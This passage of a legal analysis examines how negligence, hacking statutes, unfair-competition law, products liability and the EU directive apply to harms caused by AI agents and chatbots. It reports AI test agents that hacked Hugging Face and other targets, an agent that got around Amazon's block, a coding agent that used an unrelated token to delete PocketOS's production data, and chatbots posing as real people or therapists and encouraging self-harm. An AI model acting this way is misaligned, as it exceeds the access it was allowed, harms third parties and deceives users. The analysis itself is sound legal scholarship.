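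Hugging Face could instead rely on the agents' apparent state of mind. LASST cites METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But as with a fraud claim over the false police tip, courts have no established way to treat a model's internal state as the company's knowledge. Courts also tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. Section 1714.46 does not clearly help, because it stops a company from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not attribute the AI's "knowledge" to the company.

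California's own hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The part about causing access fits a developer well, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

| Claim | State of mind required | Harm required | Main obstacle for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | Usually injury or property damage | The economic loss rule |
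| Trespass to chattels | Intent to interfere with the property | Damage or impaired use | No intended contact |
| Federal hacking statute | Intentional access | Usually a loss of at least $5,000 | No intended access |
| California hacking statute | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | Damage or loss | Proving that OpenAI knew |

Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer, has said that a company is "fully liable" if its AI-powered security testing goes wrong, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. That is roughly right for property damage caused by negligence, but too simple for laws that require intent. Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not clearly cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system (*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion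 into Hugging Face*).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Intent is much easier to prove when a company designs an agent to enter a website whose owner objects. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. Users could ask the agent to log in to their Amazon accounts and shop for them. Amazon alleged that it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop, and that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. When Amazon added a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity allegedly released an update within a day that got around it.

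Perplexity mainly argued that its agent, Comet, acted for the customer and so had the customer's permission to use the account. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the federal and California hacking laws. She found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision supported this distinction. It held that a company broke the federal statute by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. Judge Chesney also counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent trying to block Comet towards the required $5,000 loss. The Ninth Circuit soon put her order on hold, so Perplexity could keep operating the agent for the time being.

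The agent in this case was doing what its users asked, whereas OpenAI's agents were acting on their own. Still, the case suggests that a website can make a developer's knowledge easier to prove by sending a clear objection, which it can use as evidence if the same agent returns. This works when a particular product keeps visiting a particular site. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which had no reason to tell OpenAI in advance not to attack it.

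### The absence of a damages suit

No direct victim appears to have sued OpenAI for damages by early December 2026. Hugging Face instead requested computing power to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" but thought there were "structural reasons" it had not sued. One may be that its business depends on AI developers sharing their models on its site. Hugging Face could still sue, since the federal hacking statute gives victims two years to do so.

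In the meantime, an advocacy group, a coalition of nonprofits and the state of California have sued. None of them owns the computers that the agents attacked, which largely explains the laws they sued under.

### California's unfair competition law

All three suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another law, even one the plaintiff could not enforce directly. For example, only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under California's hacking law, but other plaintiffs can try to base an unfair competition claim on a violation of it. "Unfair" is less clearly defined. Some courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, much as in the Hand formula. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the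 company did not intend to deceive anyone.

Under the statute, private plaintiffs can get an injunction or the return of money that the defendant took from them, but not damages. Those remedies suit an organisation that mainly wants to change how AI companies behave, but they would not help a company recover $1 million it had spent rebuilding its servers.

#### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Under its "unlawful" theory, LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by accessing Hugging Face's computers, taking data and introducing malicious code. Lotz reported that, to satisfy the knowledge requirement, LASST alleges OpenAI's employees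 or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

Wilful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests after taking its compromised tool offline gives LASST some support. But missing a warning or responding to it badly is not wilful blindness. Unless discovery produces messages showing that staff chose not to investigate, the evidence may establish only carelessness.

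The "unfair" theory avoids much of this problem. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. A court could find it unfair to endanger other people's computers and then expect the owners to pay for better protection, even if OpenAI did not know that a particular attack was under way.

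LASST says it suffered a loss of its own because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In 2023, a court accepted this kind of loss from a medical association that had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to respond to an insurer's policy, but it required the work to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that briefing people about dangerous technology is part of LASST's normal work.

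The main injunction LASST wants would forbid only unauthorised access that OpenAI knowingly causes. California law already forbids that, and another attack that nobody at OpenAI knew about might not violate the order. An order requiring OpenAI to test hacking agents only on isolated machines would be easier to enforce, but the judge would need enough technical evidence to define isolation. OpenAI says the attack was serious and that it has taken steps in response, but calls the suit "completely without merit".

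#### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The advocacy groups Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Their lawyers include Whitmer and the law firm that represents LASST. The groups seek an injunction on broader grounds than LASST does, arguing that the companies keep developing systems they know they cannot reliably control.

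Besides the Hugging Face attack and the false police tip, Platkin LLP's complaint cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and an agent that bypassed a paywall to get vote-count data from the state of Georgia. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

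These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that serious harm was unforeseeable. They are much weaker evidence of which current business practice is unlawful or what a judge should order each company to do. Because the five companies had different incidents with different causes, a court might find it easier to address particular failures, such as connecting a hacking test to the internet, than the decision to build advanced AI at all.

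#### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He does not have to show that the state lost money, so he avoids the biggest procedural obstacle facing the advocacy groups. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

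Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while failing to follow its own policies. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta further alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

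The deception claim may be the easiest to prove. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff did, without deciding what the agents intended or how much Hugging Face lost. But OpenAI could avoid a similar claim in future by saying less about its safeguards instead of improving them, unless another law required it to disclose them.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The total could therefore depend far more on how the judge counts violations than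 on the amount set for each one.

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which covers substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Traditional examples include blocking a highway and polluting a river. Someone harmed in the same way as everyone else generally cannot sue, but public officials can ask a court to order the defendant to end, or "abate", the nuisance.

States have tried to extend public nuisance to dangerous products, with mixed results. California courts ordered paint companies to help pay for removing lead paint from homes because the companies had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought the state was stretching the tort too far.

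Bonta has to explain why a break-in at one company interferes with a public right. He argues that OpenAI's tests endanger every computer connected to the internet and that its agents have also attacked other targets. OpenAI can respond that these were separate incidents with identifiable victims, and that it has since tightened its controls, so there is nothing left to abate. The number of incidents helps Bonta, but he will probably need evidence that the danger continues.

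When Bonta sued, Johnson reported that CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so no formal answer to either November suit was due by early December.

### Harm that reasonable care would not have prevented

Even if Hugging Face could prove negligence, another victim might not be able to. Scholars disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law needs targeted changes rather than a replacement. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products. In his view, courts already know how to handle causation problems like those AI raises, because similar ones arise in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He sees real difficulties mainly with very complex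 systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the company.

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence law is likely to leave much of the risk uncovered, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, similarly asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

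Suppose businesses use an agent to tidy their online storage a million times a year, and on average once a year it deletes a stranger's database, causing $200,000 of property damage. The expected harm is 20 cents a job. If having a person approve every deletion would cost $1 a job, reasonable care does not require it, and the stranger has no negligence claim.

People injured by careful drivers also often bear the cost themselves. But Weil makes a good point that negligence gives companies less reason to research new precautions. Suppose $100,000 of research would produce a cheap way to prevent the error. A strictly liable company would do the research, because it would save $200,000 a year. Under negligence, the company already owes nothing, so the research would not reduce its liability. A court could in theory find the company negligent for not doing the research, but a plaintiff would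 have to prove that a precaution nobody had invented was both achievable and worth the money.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor example of harm that care could not have prevented. OpenAI concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, and no company can yet guarantee it. But a careful company can plan for an unreliable model by keeping it away from other people's computers. Negligence law can deal with a failure to do that, so the attack supports Herbosch's argument on this point.

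His argument is less convincing for the agents companies are now deploying. He limits it to existing and foreseeable systems, which he describes as performing specific, targeted tasks without general intelligence. That description poorly fits hundreds of agents that coordinated an attack. A company can isolate an agent during a test, but an agent that books travel, pays suppliers or repairs software has to connect to outside computers to be useful. Without isolation, a company may take every reasonable precaution and still have an agent that sometimes harms strangers.

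## Treating AI software as a defective product

People injured by an AI system may have a products liability claim even if the company took reasonable care. Since the 1960s, most American states have held commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective, but not what any employee knew or did wrong. This would help with the AI claims that fail for lack of scienter, but proving that software is defective often takes much the same evidence as proving negligence.

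### Manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The bottler is liable even if its inspections were excellent. Software rarely has this kind of defect, because every copy is the same. Courts will probably treat a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous answers as part of its design, because the same model gives other people good answers. A plaintiff could still argue that a dangerous answer is like the cracked bottle, since no developer intended it.

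Courts use two tests to identify design defects, which affect every unit of a product. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test works for a car whose brakes fail at low speed, but it works badly for an AI agent's access to passwords because most people have no particular expectations about that.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and usually compares the design with a safer alternative. Many states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California lets plaintiffs use either this test or the consumer expectations test. Under its risk-utility test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2015 Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations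 test and declined to require proof of an alternative design. The same chatbot could therefore be found defective in one state but not in another.

The third kind of defect is a failure to warn about a foreseeable danger. The plaintiff has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury. A parent who would have deleted an app could plausibly show this, but a warning on a voice-cloning website would not protect a man who answers a scammer's call.

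### Proposing a safer design

A lawyer for the father who lost $9,000 to a scammer using a clone of his daughter's voice could propose voice-cloning software that asks the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and makes the clone only if the live voice matches the uploaded sample. Two of the companies that Consumer Reports tested already asked for recorded consent or live audio, so such a check is feasible. The defendant might reply that the check would shut out people who have lost their voices to illness and want to recreate them from old recordings. The lawyer could answer by adding a manual review for those users. She would still have to show that the check would have stopped this scammer, who might have switched to free software.

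Suppose a company sells an agent that writes weekly temperature reports for cold-storage warehouses. The agent only needs to read the sensors, but the company gives it an administrator's password. One night the agent turns off the freezers to save electricity and spoils $300,000 of food belonging to the warehouse's customers. If the chance of this is one in 5,000 per warehouse per year, the expected annual loss is $60 per warehouse. A read-only password costs $20 a year and prevents almost all of that loss, so the original design is probably defective. If the agent also had to adjust the freezers, the plaintiff's lawyer could propose fixed temperature limits instead. She should not propose that a person approve every adjustment if that would cost $500 a year, because that exceeds the expected loss.

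This applies the Hand formula to the product instead of the company's conduct. California bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that the bar does not cover strict products liability. A plaintiff there could therefore use a later restriction on the agent's password as evidence of a defect.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because nobody programs their individual answers. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. The article suggests that such systems may therefore not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. However, a plaintiff usually does not have to identify the faulty part of the model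 itself, because she can point to something around it, such as a missing age check or a disabled filter. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly focus their complaints on such features, including guardrails, default settings and how a system passes a dangerous conversation to a human.

### Why courts hesitated to call software a product

Products liability developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and courts were reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the plaintiffs' complaint was about the book's ideas rather than its paper and binding. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage authors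 from sharing ideas.

Other courts had held that aeronautical charts were products after pilots relied on faulty ones and crashed. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those cases by comparing a chart to a compass, a tool used for its mechanical accuracy. It suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A warehouse agent fits that description well, but a chatbot that gives advice about mushrooms looks more like the encyclopedia.

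Companies also often license software or provide it online, so they can describe it as a service. Strict liability does not normally cover services. Many software failures have cost people money without causing physical injury, so customers have sued under their contracts and courts have rarely had to decide whether the software was a product.

Social media cases made it harder for courts to avoid deciding whether software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal judge in California instead examined particular features, such as age verification, and allowed some product liability claims to proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as extending that approach from social media to a chatbot.

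### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. He became deeply attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from other activities, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

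The case also involved a kind of impersonation. Garcia alleged that many of the chatbots, when asked, insisted that they were real people. Some had labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist", and Sewell had used one that posed as a licensed therapist. Judge Anne Conway allowed a claim under Florida's consumer protection law because Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real. But she noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist chatbot had a licence.

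The main ruling on products liability came in May 2025 from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Garcia objected to the chatbots' sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also to features of the app: it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Judge Conway held that the app was a product only insofar as the claims arose from such features, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

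The distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's human mannerisms, which consist largely of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept that reasoning broadly, plaintiffs could turn almost any complaint about an answer into a complaint about the design that allowed it.

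The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that the developer could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what made the chatbots' words expressive. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is making an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to an AI model.

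Conway did not rule that chatbot output lacks First Amendment protection, and the defendants could have argued again, with better evidence, that it is protected. The argument has some force, because people use chatbots to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and a state that could punish a company for any answer it disliked would be restricting what they can read. But a claim about a missing age check might survive even if the output were fully protected, and the First Amendment allows liability for some harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation.

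Conway also allowed Garcia's claims for negligence and failure to warn, along with a claim that Google had aided the developer. Unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, which treated ISIS like any other user, Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to the developer. The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother had not been present.

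The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* slightly overstates the result, since one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Duffy, a CNN reporter, wrote that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

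### The suits against OpenAI

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, they have a good alternative design, because OpenAI had already built and paid for it.

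| Suit | Products claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* (August 2025) | Strict liability for design defect and failure to warn, plus negligence versions of both | Unfair competition, wrongful death, survival |
| Estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams (December 2025) | Strict liability | Negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death, survival |
| Florida (June 2026) | Strict liability for design defect and failure to warn | Consumer protection, negligence, gross negligence, fraud, public nuisance |
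| Eight other states (October 2026) | Not the main theory | Mainly consumer protection |

Wrongful death and survival claims let a family or estate sue after someone dies, but they must still prove an underlying wrong, such as a defective design.

On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, be coordinated under one judge. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused any challenges to the complaints until that judge was appointed. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame features such as ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. National Law Review reported in May that, despite the proceeding's title, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is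 a product.

Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing in state court. OpenAI wanted to pause the federal case while the state case proceeded, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General argues that ordinary people would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that safer designs were available. The first argument is promising because people do have expectations about what a chatbot will suggest unprompted. The argument about safer designs is weaker. The complaint proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and faults OpenAI for ignoring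 its scientists and dissolving safety teams. Those choices may show carelessness, but the complaint does not describe a different product that a jury could compare with ChatGPT. The state will also have to connect the alleged defects to particular injuries, which is difficult when it claims harm to the "general public."

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values,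 according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Deception is probably easier for these states to prove than a design defect, because they do not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The same is probably true of California's claim that OpenAI misrepresented its controls. But only a design claim directly pressures OpenAI to change the product.

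OpenAI says it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age. If OpenAI added these protections after a plaintiff was injured, California's rule on later improvements could let the plaintiff use them to show that a safer ChatGPT was possible.

### The social media verdicts

Plaintiffs suing AI companies often follow the approach that worked against social media companies. In November 2025, Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that juries should decide whether companies had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). In March 2026, the first of those juries found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta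 to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

Neither verdict establishes that software is a product. The New Mexico case was about consumer protection, and Kuhl had dismissed the strict products liability claims in the Los Angeles cases in 2023 while letting negligence claims continue. But the Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can blame an injury on features such as endless scrolling, separately from the posts a user saw.

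That theory applies well to ChatGPT's memory, its age checks and the ways it prolongs conversations. AI companies are also in a weaker position than Meta on Section 230, because the chatbot itself generates the harmful text. However, words are more central to the injury than they were in Meta's case. A jury can consider endless scrolling without reading any posts, but it can hardly decide whether ChatGPT was too agreeable without reading what it wrote. OpenAI therefore has a better argument than Meta did that the plaintiffs are really suing over expression.

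Product liability fits voice cloners and agents better, because a voice cloner's consent check is plainly a product feature and an agent that turns off a freezer is not expressing an idea.

### When the injured person is a bystander

The father who received the scam call may have a products claim even though he never used the cloning software, and so may the owners of the spoiled food, who never used the warehouse agent. California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, reasoning that they need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. Florida followed in 1976 for bystanders whose injuries the seller could foresee.

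Suzanne Adams's estate is relying on a product-defect claim, and so, in effect, are people suing over shootings and other attacks by ChatGPT users. These plaintiffs still have to show that a defect caused the attack, even though a person chose to commit it. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Chat logs could make such a case much stronger or weaker, because an attack is more foreseeable if the user described a plan in detail than if they asked ordinary questions about guns.

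Hugging Face was also a bystander, but it would probably have to rely on negligence. Strict products liability generally applies only to products that a company has sold or otherwise supplied to others, and OpenAI was running its own test, partly with a model it had not released.

### Lost data, money and reputation

Products liability developed to cover injuries to people and damage to their property. It generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law, under another version of the economic loss rule. In 1986 the Supreme Court applied that rule to ships whose turbines had broken down. The companies operating the ships could not use products liability to recover repair costs and lost income, because the turbines had damaged only themselves.

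The father's claim therefore probably fails even if his lawyer proves that the voice cloner should have had a consent check. The owners of the spoiled food have a much better claim, because food is physical property. If an agent deletes a stranger's database, the strength of the stranger's claim is somewhere in between, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the database runs a hospital's equipment and its deletion injures a patient, that disagreement matters much less to the patient's claim, because the injury is physical.

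Harm to reputation fits product liability worst. Robby Starbuck could describe Google's AI as a defective product that produces false accusations, but his claim would still be about the meaning of words. It would also let a public figure avoid proving actual malice. In 1988 the Supreme Court stopped public figures from avoiding that requirement by suing for emotional distress over a publication, and it would probably treat a product liability claim the same way.

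### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 classifies software as a product. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems whether they run on the user's device or online, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would also classify AI systems as products.

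A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity rules and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, though evidence of one would surely help. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to provide security updates.

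The rules on proof could matter even more. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so an injured person may have no access to a developer's test records. Under the directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

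This would help with opaque AI models, because a claimant could still win even if nobody could explain a particular output. But companies can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. A developer could not easily use this defence if researchers had already published work on that type of failure.

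Under the directive, however, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, or loss of data used for professional purposes.

| Harm | Covered by the EU directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective chatbot causes a diagnosed psychological illness | Yes |
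| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No |
| A voice-clone scam costs a father $9,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal | Not for damage to reputation alone |

Victims in the last three rows may still have claims under other national laws.

It is also unclear how the directive will apply to bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the physical paper. The new directive also distinguishes software from information, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's medical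 advice is like the column. An injured user could answer that the chatbot is software designed to generate advice, and that it is unsafe if it regularly generates dangerous advice.

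## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

OpenAI made and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the victim had one obvious company to blame. But many businesses use an agent that one company built on another company's model, connect it to a third company's servers and give it their own instructions. If the agent does damage, a court may have to divide the loss among all four.

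### The PocketOS incident

An incident in April 2026 involved four companies. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider, and wrote code with Cursor, a tool that was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April the Cursor agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

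A token works like a password. PocketOS had reportedly created this one to manage web domains, but it also let anyone who held it delete live data without confirmation. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single command had removed the database and all the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

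No lawsuit over the deletion appears to have been filed by early December. One reason may be that the lasting loss was fairly small. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of responding to Crane's post. PocketOS could still have claimed for the outage and staff time.

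### Five questions for a court

The rules on negligence and defective products lead to five questions in such cases, roughly in the order below, although no statute gives courts a checklist.

Three companies controlled different parts of the design. Anthropic trained the model. Cursor built the agent around it and set the rules for when the agent had to ask for approval. Railway designed the tokens and kept the backups in the same volume as the data. The maker of a component is generally liable for a finished product only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it. PocketOS could argue that a model that deletes data without checking is defective. But every current model makes mistakes, and Cursor could have required approval for deletions without changing the model.

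Liability depends partly on who gave the agent access and who gave it authority. Access is what the agent can technically do, and authority is what someone has allowed it to do. PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, which gave the agent access to the live data but no authority to delete it. Leaving it there was careless if PocketOS knew what the token could do. If Railway did not make the token's powers clear, it bears more of the blame.

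PocketOS gave the instruction, but it asked for a routine job on a test system. It would be in a worse position if it had told the agent to fix the problem by any means necessary, or had switched off approval prompts.

Legal economists call the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose, with invented figures, that Railway has 50,000 customers and could add a confirmation step for $50,000, or $1 per customer. If each customer instead had to pay $200 a year for separate backups, Railway's precaution would be far cheaper. But separate backups also protect against hackers, fires and human error, so they may be worth buying anyway. A court can find that both Railway and the customer were careless.

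A later act can break the chain of causation and relieve earlier wrongdoers of liability if it was independent and hard to foresee. If a PocketOS engineer had read a warning that the deletion was permanent and then approved it, Cursor and Railway would have a good argument that they weren't liable, but nobody appears to have done so. The agent's own choice is unlikely to qualify, because a mistaken command is one of the main risks of letting an agent run commands. California's section 1714.46 also bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

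| Company | Main argument against it | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Its model deleted data without checking what it was | It did not control the token, the approval rules or the backups |
| Cursor (tool maker) | Its agent could run a destructive command without approval | PocketOS exposed a powerful token |
| Railway (cloud provider) | A token for managing domains could erase live data and its backups | It carried out a command that came with a valid token |
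| PocketOS (customer) | It left the token readable and relied on backups in the same volume | It did not know the token's power and had assigned a job on the test system |

On these facts, Cursor and Railway look more exposed to liability than Anthropic, and PocketOS would probably bear part of its own loss. The agent's written confession, mentioned in Crane's headline, would be weak evidence of anyone's fault, like the confession in Starbuck's complaint against Google. The record of commands, approvals and permissions would be much more useful.

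### Vicarious liability

Under the main form of vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule already applies to AI companies' human staff, so if a Railway engineer carelessly designed the tokens, Railway would be liable for that carelessness.

Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' torts, does not apply directly to AI agents. In American law, an agency relationship requires one person to agree to act for another and under that person's control. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that software cannot enter such a relationship because it is not a legal person and cannot consent or owe duties of loyalty. Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have committed a tort, which software cannot do because it has no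 legal duties to breach.

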